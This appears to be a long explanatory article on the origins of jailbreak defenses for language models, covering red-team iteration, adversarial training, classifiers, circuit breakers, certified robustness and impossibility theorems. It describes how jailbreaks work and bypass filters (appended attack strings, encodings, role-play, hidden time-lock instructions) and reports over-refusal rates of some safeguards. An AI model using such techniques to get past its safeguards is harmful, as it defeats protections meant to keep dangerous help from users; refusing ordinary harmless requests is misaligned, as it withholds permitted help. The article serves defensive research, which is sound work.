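# How deployed jailbreak defenses were developed: red-team iteration and robustness theory

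## Jailbreak defenses and what it means to ask where they came from

A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The word applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers first train these models to predict text from an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then train them further to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in 2022. Developers have since added defenses, mainly adversarial training, circuit breakers and classifiers that screen conversations. The people who build and test these defenses give different accounts of how much came from finding and fixing attacks and how much came from earlier ideas.

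*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early working definition of a jailbreak. An attacker takes a request that the model would refuse, submits a modified version, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original. The attacker can use the chat window but cannot see the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. This definition ignores whether the answer is correct or detailed, so it is too loose for the misuse that worries developers most, in which a person without scientific training tries to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person would need help with many separate steps and could not check the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain and yield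 detailed answers. The threshold differs between tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, required success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 required detailed answers to all eight of its questions.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or human judgments about which requests to decline. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why this fails under attack. The first is competing objectives. The model has also learned to continue text plausibly and to obey instructions, and an attacker can frame a request so that refusing it would conflict with both. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than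 safety training does, so a model can understand unusual encodings or formats in which it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks from it. They tried the attacks on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The prompts included 32 harmful ones taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, and 317 others that the researchers did not look at while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers' sets. The result on those 32 is more telling because the developers had used examples of this kind to guide safety training. Wei and colleagues also argued that jailbreaks may be inherent to such training and that larger models will not fix the problem, but tests on models from spring 2023 cannot establish that by themselves.

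Later results point the same way. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its own training blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The set included many of the most effective known attacks, so the figure does not describe ordinary attempts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of mismatched generalization to combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can still succeed in combination.

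### What red teams do

A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system with its developer's permission to find weaknesses. Red-teamers include employees, contractors, members of the public who compete for bounties, and two government institutions, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Official testers often get far more access than a real attacker would. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutions unprotected versions of its models, prototype safeguards before launch, documents on the safeguards' architecture and its classifiers' live scores. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

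Red-teamers and developers work in rounds. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI probed prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testing began again, with meetings about once a week from May to August 2025. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train classifiers further.

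Red-teaming has two easily confused functions: it finds attacks for the developer to defend against, and it provides evidence of how strong the resulting defense is. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a public purpose, informing governments about AI's risks, and a private one, helping developers strengthen their systems. Even a defense designed without any input from red teams may depend entirely on their tests for its reputation.

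### The main defenses

The survey *SoK* (2026) sorts jailbreak defenses by the stage at which they act: filters on the user's input, changes to the model itself, interventions while it generates an answer, and filters on the finished answer.

Adversarial training changes the model by training it on attacks, found beforehand or during training, so that it resists them. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, as a form of worst-case optimization, and later adapted it to language models.

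A circuit breaker is a change trained into a model that disrupts its internal states when it begins to produce harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced the technique. The paper's main version, representation rerouting, pushes harmful internal states away from their original direction.

Constitutional classifiers are models that flag harmful exchanges so that the system can block them. Anthropic trains them on synthetic data, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution").

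### Three accounts of their origin

On the attack-and-patch account, these defenses result from repeated rounds in which somebody finds an attack and the developer changes the defense to stop it. The OpenAI and AISI collaboration is a clear example. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads red-teaming at AISI, describes attackers and defenders as co-evolving. Because no defense had proved fully robust, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block whole classes of them after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. The attack-and-patch account explains less well why there was a classifier, or any other particular mechanism, to patch.

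The prior-ideas account starts from that gap and treats the defenses as applications of what researchers already believed about robustness or about how models represent meaning internally. The clearest support comes from Zou and colleagues, who drew on representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal states. They call their method "attack-agnostic" because the internal states behind a harmful answer do not depend on which attack elicited it. Some work combines this approach with attack data. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* reports that attacks share a mechanism, the suppression of a single internal "refusal feature", and uses that finding to simulate attacks with little computation during adversarial training. All such papers call for some caution, because researchers have reasons to present a method as derived from a principle and seldom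 publish the trial and error that preceded it.

According to the security-engineering account, the decisive ideas came from protecting computer systems and other hazardous technology. Engineers in these fields first write down a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can do and which outcome the defense must prevent. They then stack imperfect layers of defense to make attacks harder, without expecting to make them impossible. Sharma and colleagues worked in this order. They considered what a non-expert would need to build a weapon and concluded that universal jailbreaks mattered most. They then justified using several classifiers together by the "swiss-cheese" model, in which each layer covers holes in the others.

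Measurements of the money and time needed to find a jailbreak are consistent with this account. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $58 for the weakest of four leading models. Testers found none for the two strongest and estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000. AISI's testers broke every system they tried, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations, according to Computer Weekly. Davies adds that general capability is only weakly related to jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097, about a tenth of the variation), which suggests that robustness takes deliberate investment. FAR.AI concludes that closing the gap between developers requires no scientific breakthrough, but this applies to spreading existing defenses, and inventing them may still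 have required one.

Where jailbreak defenses came from matters to a wider argument over whether alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, advances by empirical iteration or by conceptual insight. If attack-and-patch cycles produced most of today's protection, that favors a strategy of building systems, watching them fail and repairing them. This strategy requires that somebody notice the failures and that they do little damage the first time. Jailbreaks meet those conditions fairly well, because a red team can produce them in private and a grader can recognize them, but a flaw that stays hidden until it does serious harm would not. If earlier ideas were decisive, the case for research that answers no known attack is stronger, although Peng and colleagues point to computer vision, where a decade of work and thousands of papers on robustness brought only "limited progress".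 The security-engineering account fits neither side neatly, because building a threat model is conceptual work but can be done well without a theory of how neural networks function.

### Idea, details and grounds for belief

A single answer about where a whole defense came from tends to mislead, as an episode from June 2026 shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic withdrew the model and trained an improved classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless programming requests. Access returned on July 1.

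The Amazon report led Anthropic to change where its classifier drew the line between allowed and blocked requests, but Anthropic was already using a classifier as part of a layered design. The episode therefore only looks like pure attack-and-patch. The classifiers in this design deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, creating a safety margin so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those requests and nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive.

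The basic idea of a defense, its design details, and the evidence for its effectiveness can therefore have separate origins, as they did for circuit breakers. On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues present the method as a response to their own attack of July 2023 and the many jailbreaks that followed. Known failures thus motivated the work, but the idea came from representation engineering. The team chose adjustable settings by performance on a fixed set of known attacks, so attack data influenced the design of even an "attack-agnostic" method. The evidence for its effectiveness came from tests against attacks absent from the training, and this evidence proved the most fragile of the three. Peng and colleagues note that representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker technique, was publicly broken within hours of its release, and Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Robust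 Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original robustness claims may be too high.

Details of a defense can also come from concerns other than attacks. Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind Fable 5's biology classifier to let more harmless requests through (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) saved computation by putting a classifier that uses less compute in front of one that uses more (*Constitutional Classifiers++*).

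### Four tests of origin

The simplest way to test where a defense came from is to check whether the idea came before the failure it addresses. The failure came first for the exchange classifier, which judges a model's output together with the input that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues introduce it after describing attacks that got past their company's earlier classifiers. The same system also uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and for these they cite work from 2016, years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. But chronology doesn't always show why a defense was adopted, because an old idea may go unused until a failure makes it attractive.

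A second test is whether a component can be traced to a named break. Anthropic reports that government testers built a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguard architecture instead of patching the one exploit. The restructuring passes this test because a specific break prompted it, even though the response was general. Failing to find a break is much weaker evidence about a component's origin. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the bounty programs OpenAI and Anthropic run for chemical and biological jailbreaks require secrecy from participants, in Anthropic's case even about flaws it has already fixed, so the public record must understate how many components began as repairs.

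It also matters whether a theory entails a component or only suggests it. A theory entails a component if any defense that meets the theory's requirements must include it, and suggests a component if it only makes that component sensible to try. The swiss-cheese model supports using several layers but doesn't specify what they should be. Zou and colleagues list several training objectives that count as circuit breaking, and they prefer the one that best balanced robustness against preserved ability. In such cases, theory narrowed the options and researchers chose among them by experiment.

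The last test is to remove a component and measure what changes. In Anthropic's evaluation with the 10,000 synthetic attempts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers clearly matter, but their training data combined examples generated from written rules with versions rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. That would require training classifiers without one or the other. If the defense held up without the known jailbreaks, there would be much less reason to credit it to attack-and-patch, and likewise for the rules and prior design. The comparison would also need adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the particular defense under test, because a fixed set of old attacks can miss the weakness that the removed component used to cover.

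## Robustness theory and how much of it applies to language models

On the prior-ideas account, developers drew on existing ideas about robustness, which came mainly from image recognition. In 2013 researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples, and by the time ChatGPT appeared, the field had spent nine years looking for defenses.

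### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training chooses a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to make the average error on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example with its worst allowed version. They fix a set S of changes that an attacker may make to an input, then look for the parameters θ that solve

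min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over examples. The inner maximization is an attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss the most, and the outer minimization is the defense. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

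For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved by hand. Suppose the classifier computes a score by multiplying three input coordinates by the weights (1, −2, 1) and adding the results, then picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers the first and third coordinates and raises the second, which reduces the score by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. An input that scored 0.3 now scores −0.1, so its class changes. If an input scored above 0.4, no allowed change can alter its class, even one nobody has thought of.

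Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst change with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that a network trained against the method would resist any attack that relies on gradients (the slopes that show how the loss responds to small changes). The evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that isolated, worse changes could exist, so a trained network only approximates the exact guarantee in the equation.

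The approximation still helped considerably. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network trained with it classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the figure was 45.8%, compared with 87.3% for unaltered images. The results also depended on the attack used in training. Networks trained on large changes from a quick one-step attack learned to classify the images that attack produced, but showed no resistance to the stronger search.

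### Certified robustness

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method intended to escape the "cat-and-mouse game" in which stronger attacks kept breaking defenses that had looked sound. The method takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change how often each answer is returned.

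With two classes, the answer provably stays the same for every change shorter than the certified radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Length here means the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels.

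The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. For a change of length d, that share drops most when the classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the change, and it then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the winning label keeps at least a 75% share after a change of length 0.3, and at least half after a change of 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing else about the classifier, so it works for networks too large for other methods of proof.

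However, the certified changes are small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. A radius of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change ten pixels by about a third of their range. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 67% at the setting used for radius 0.5 and 44% at the one used for radius 3.

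### Why text is different

Both methods start from a set of allowed changes. This set is well justified for images, because slightly altering every pixel in a picture of a cat does not change the correct label. Text has no comparable set, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording or a translation can preserve it. The number of changed characters or words is therefore a poor measure of whether two requests are equally dangerous.

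A jailbreaker also does not need to be subtle. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that an attacker can add conspicuous gibberish longer than the original request. Defenses that rely on changes being small do not apply to such an attack.

The correct label is as hard to define as the set of allowed perturbations. An image has one correct class, but the harm in a chatbot's answer depends on what it means, who receives it and what that person already has. The same paragraph of microbiology may be coursework in one conversation and a missing step toward a weapon in another. Researchers usually have a judge, often another language model, decide whether an answer is harmful, and the judge's errors then carry over into the mathematical results.

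### Certificates for language models

Researchers have obtained guarantees for language models by limiting the kinds of attack the guarantees cover. The erase-and-check method of Kumar and colleagues covers attackers who add text to a harmful request without changing the request. The simplest version deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time from the end of a prompt, up to a set limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened prompt. The system rejects the original prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker appended no more tokens than the limit, one of the shortened prompts is the harmful request alone, so the system catches every request the filter would have flagged without the added text.

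With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, this method certified 92% of harmful prompts, while 97% of safe prompts passed. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, so measuring it required no attacks. The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker may put tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 120 tokens, removing every possible set of 20 would take more than 10²² checks. The certificate also doesn't cover a reworded or encoded request, which counts as a new prompt that the filter may or may not detect. According to Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization, safety training is weakest on these inputs.

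*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing more directly. The system makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, collects the model's responses and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether the jailbreak worked. If each altered copy independently has a 0.8 probability of stopping an attack, the probability that a majority of eleven copies will stop it is about 0.99.

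The design is based on an observation about an attack that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, an automated method that appends a machine-generated string to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that changing a tenth of the characters in such a string could cut the attack's success rate below 1%. For their certificate, they turned this observation into an assumption, called k-instability, that the attack always fails once k or more characters of the string have changed. The corresponding theorem for images needs no such assumption about the attack.

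Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. Attack success rates fell gradually as more characters were changed. In one of their fitted curves for Llama 2, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes, and the curve levels off at about 4%. They propose a weaker guarantee, that an attack fails with a probability estimated from data. This fits the evidence better, but the estimate comes from known attacks and applies to one model and one type of attack, so the certificate only summarizes statistically how known jailbreaks performed.

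Work on certification continues. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random typing errors with changes meant to preserve meaning, because character noise reduces usefulness too much for the robustness it adds. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, with a guarantee that holds for a bounded number of changes to the prompt. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis meant to cover smoothing defenses in general.

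Evidence that any of this reached products is harder to find. The deployed filters named in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) are Meta's Llama Guard and the content-moderation tools of Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The paper presents them as classifiers and filters and mentions no certificates. This list is too short to show whether any developer uses smoothing or erase-and-check elsewhere in its systems.

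### What the impossibility results rule out

Other theorists have tried to prove that whole families of defenses must fail. Each theorem depends on particular assumptions about the model, the filter and the attacker, so the results are less general than the papers' abstracts can make them seem.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which source is speaking. A prompt made of text typical of the bad source shifts the model's weight toward it, however small α was at the start. The theorem guarantees that some prompt of

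(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's behavior within ε of the bad source's level, where β measures how much evidence an average sentence supplies. Take α at about two in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, values in line with their rough estimates for Llama models. Five sentences are then enough. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two more.

Because of the logarithm, training that makes bad behavior very rare may still offer little protection. But the result requires α to be above zero and the two sources to be distinguishable, so it does not apply to a model from which the behavior has been removed completely. It also does not apply if prompt length is strictly limited. The experiments used separately tuned models in place of the two sources, which nobody can extract, and tested traits such as agreeableness, which are very different from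 detailed technical help. The theorem also covers only the model itself. Wolf and colleagues extend it to a system that picks the best of several answers, but that system must always return one of them, so the extension does not cover a filter that can return nothing.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behavior belongs to a given nontrivial class. A filter that must judge the programs a model writes therefore cannot always be right. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

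Their second result does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a model will apply any reversible transformation, such as encryption, to its answer when a user asks, and that forbidden text is still forbidden after a transformation its recipient can reverse. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a transformed version of a forbidden one. A filter without information about which transformations the user can reverse must either allow every answer or block every answer.

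This is a serious problem for a filter that reads only the output. An exchange classifier also reads the request, which may reveal the transformation, and Glukhov and colleagues do not prove an equivalent theorem for inputs. They do warn that an input can contain a program whose effect is hard to predict without running it, and that an attacker can split a forbidden task into pieces that are each permissible. Their theoretical paper, from July 2023, recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, which agrees with the security-engineering account.

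Two papers from November 2026 extend the argument from computability. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It proves that no algorithm can block exactly the programs with a given dangerous behavior, and that no finite blacklist can block them all. The blacklist result counts against the simplest form of attack-and-patch, in which each patch blocks one known case, but a trained classifier generalizes beyond its examples. The first result still allows for a guardrail that also blocks some harmless programs, and Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with the safety margin around Fable 5. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states that its results do not imply a minimum average error, so an imperfect guardrail may still be accurate enough to be useful.

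Ball and colleagues' main theorem is that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic tool that is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to solve. They use one to hide a harmful instruction inside an innocent-looking prompt, so that the model has time to recover the instruction but the filter does not.

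The theorem's weak point is the model used to prove it. Ball and colleagues prove that some model behaves this way by constructing one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they accept that this may be contrived. They reply that contrived flaws tend to become real, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a seemingly artificial weakness in Ethereum smart contracts. A better reason to take the theorem seriously is that its hidden puzzles are an extreme case of mismatched generalization.

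A companion theorem covers filters that read the model's answer, and it holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the filter in this theorem receives both prompt and answer, while the definition of harm depends on the answer alone. The result therefore still applies to classifiers that read the whole exchange. It does not apply where anyone can tell a harmful answer from a safe one, and Ball and colleagues grant that output filters are trivial to build in such cases. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Weapon instructions clear enough for a novice to follow are probably easier to recognize.

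Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. Anthropic's later classifiers use linear probes, which read those internals, but probes are years older than the theorem, so this is weak evidence that the theorem influenced the design.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) explicitly limits its theorems to wrappers around a model that preserve usefulness and are continuous, meaning that small changes in the input produce small changes in the result. The theorems do not cover safety training, combinations of defenses, human review or discontinuous filters, such as a classifier that either blocks or allows an exchange. Together, these papers make a strong case against promising a perfect, general-purpose filter. They do not measure how much effort it takes to break a particular product, which is what matters if the aim is to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult.

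### How adversarial training earned its standing

Researchers came to trust adversarial training for images because it survived attacks that broke rival defenses; theory alone had not persuaded them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defenses resisted an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the slopes that guide an attack useless or misleading but left the damaging inputs in place. New attacks that worked around this problem broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

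The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training. Under attack, the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure they had reported. Four competing defenses, tested on the same images with the same limit on how much the attacker could change them, fell to between 0% and 9%. One team had combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved alone, because the team had trained against a weaker attack.

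By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with results against adaptive attacks, yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen that they selected. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without properly adapting it to the new one. The accuracy of one adversarially trained network with an added defense fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied the same kind of testing to twelve defenses for language models.

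Research on image defenses is also relevant to the swiss-cheese argument for layers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defenses and found them not much stronger than their individual parts, because an adaptive attacker could defeat all the parts at once. Layers in a commercial product can add more protection, since an attacker who triggers one may lose the account, but the result suggests that we shouldn't simply add up their separate strengths.

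### Where theory and iteration meet

Theory and iteration are hard to contrast in this history because adversarial training is itself a fast attack-and-patch cycle. At each step, a program attacks the current network and the training algorithm adjusts the network in response. Theory defined the set of allowed changes and the goal of finding the worst one, but it did not provide a search method that worked. Mądry and colleagues found theirs by experiment, and the failure of one-step training shows how much the choice of method mattered.

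Theory also made outsiders' tests more informative. An attacker knows exactly what would refute a claim such as "47% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 of its range". Athalye and colleagues observe that one successful attack is enough to break a defense, while the defender has to show that none can succeed. A precise claim that survives years of attempts to refute it therefore deserves more confidence than a vague one that nobody has yet broken.

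Language-model developers could use the objective from robustness theory but not the set S. Adversarial training of language models starts instead from a finite list of jailbreaks that red teams and attack programs have already found. Minimizing the worst-case loss over that list means fixing whichever known attack currently works best, which is hard to tell apart from attack-and-patch. The objective adds something more only if the search during training also finds attacks that weren't on the list.

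## Adversarial training, from worst-case optimization to fine-tuning on red-team finds

Researchers use "adversarial training" for two procedures. In the first, which came from image recognition, a program searches for a damaging input at each training step and the network immediately learns from it. In the second, people or programs attack a trained model, and the developer fine-tunes it on the attacks that worked. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use the term for both in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They describe developers as finding flaws by red-teaming and fixing them by adversarial training, and they cite both Mądry's work on images and OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

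The two procedures also change a model in different ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that training against small changes to the input makes a network smoother, so that similar inputs get the same answer. A red-teamer can write any input, so training against red-team attacks has to restrict what the model will output, whatever the input.

### Fine-tuning on what red teams find

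Researchers were breaking and fixing dialogue systems before ChatGPT. A 2019 paper by Dinan and colleagues has "Build it break it fix it for dialogue safety" in its title. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) define red-teaming to include repair. Testers probe a model for harmful outputs, and developers then update it to avoid them.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices to score replies for harmlessness. In rejection sampling, the system wrote 16 replies and showed only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the researchers trained the assistant itself to write replies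 that scored well. The workers then attacked the resulting models.

The project collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from some 50 workers. By the workers' ratings, the rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues suspected this was partly because those models gave evasive answers. The RLHF models appeared to become more resistant as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters when judged by the preference model's scores, which they had been trained to maximize, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Both kinds of model still gave some harmful replies.

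The data had gaps that more crowdworkers of the same kind might not have filled. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a class of role-play attacks missing from the data set, and nobody had tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. The attacker and three reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether the workers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons and drugs. Crowdworkers can recognize an insult far more reliably than a harmful laboratory protocol, and this kind of fine-tuning depends on somebody recognizing the failure.

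In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for failures. One language model wrote questions, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the questioner better at provoking such answers. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. A developer who fine-tuned on that collection would have trained the chatbot against the same weakness thousands of times.

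Perez and colleagues didn't retrain the chatbot on these failures. They suggested several repairs, such as blocking certain phrases or deleting material from the training data, where one offensive joke appeared 546 times. They also proposed training the attacking and defending models together, so that the system would repeatedly find and fix its own failures, but they left this to future work.

Microsoft went through the whole cycle repeatedly with its Phi-3 models, which have between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes what the company calls a "break-fix" cycle in five stages:

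1. The safety team assembles training data from modified public data sets and from new examples that address problems the red team has reported.
2. It fine-tunes the model on this data, first on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones.
3. It runs automated tests and picks the most promising versions.
4. A separate red team attacks those versions.
5. The company identifies the remaining weaknesses, which determine the data for the next round.

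The paper mentions "several rounds" without giving a number. The testers played either an ordinary user who asks directly for harmful material, in a single message or over a conversation, or a moderately skilled attacker who uses published jailbreaks, simple encodings or gradual escalation. Microsoft chose these roles to represent the most common ways users might seek harmful content, so the cycle was not designed around a determined expert.

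On prompts the red team had used, the final models gave on average 75% fewer harmful responses than the models without this training. This is good evidence that the cycle fixed problems the team had found, but much weaker evidence of protection against other attacks, because the same team's reports had shaped the training data. In a separate automated jailbreak test that simulated whole conversations, the three Phi-3 models had failure rates of 10.7% to 12.3%. The rates were 11.4% for Google's Gemma 7B, 13.0% for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 15.6% for Mistral 7B, so Phi-3's advantage over its competitors was small or absent.

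After this training, Phi-3-small also refused 26.4% of a public set of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3 and 0.4% for Microsoft's earlier Phi-2. However, Phi-2 refused only 1.5% of the harmful prompts in the same benchmark, while Phi-3-small refused 96.5%.

Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the series, resisted common jailbreaks in four languages when Microsoft's red team tested it. But role-play over several turns still produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. Anthropic had described role-play attacks two years earlier. A developer can know about a class of attack and still fail to remove it, because each round of fine-tuning uses only particular examples of it.

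All these models are now old, but developers have kept using the cycle. In the 2025 and 2026 cases described earlier, they applied it to the safeguards around the model. OpenAI trained its classifiers further after AISI's testing, and Anthropic trained an improved classifier after the Amazon report.

### Putting the attacker inside the training loop

Developers of language models were slow to adopt the original form of adversarial training because searching for attacks on text takes so much computation. An image attack can follow the gradient, but text consists of separate tokens, so a program has to try substitutions. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, needed about 20 minutes on a high-end processor to build one attack against a model with 7 billion parameters.

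Researchers therefore tried compromises that required less computation. Mazeika and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts with disappointing results, and Ge and colleagues, who generated new attacks four times during training. Mazeika and colleagues' own method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), updates its attacks at every step. To save computation, it keeps old attacks and continues improving them instead of starting afresh each time, a technique taken from research on fast adversarial training for images.

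R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks, each paired with the opening of a harmful answer that the attack is meant to elicit. At each training step, the program

1. picks eight attacks at random from the pool,
2. improves each one with five rounds of GCG against the current model,
3. changes the model so that these attacks work less well, and
4. returns the improved attacks to the pool.

Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool, to keep the attacks varied. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

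L = −log(1 − p) − log(r) + L_chat

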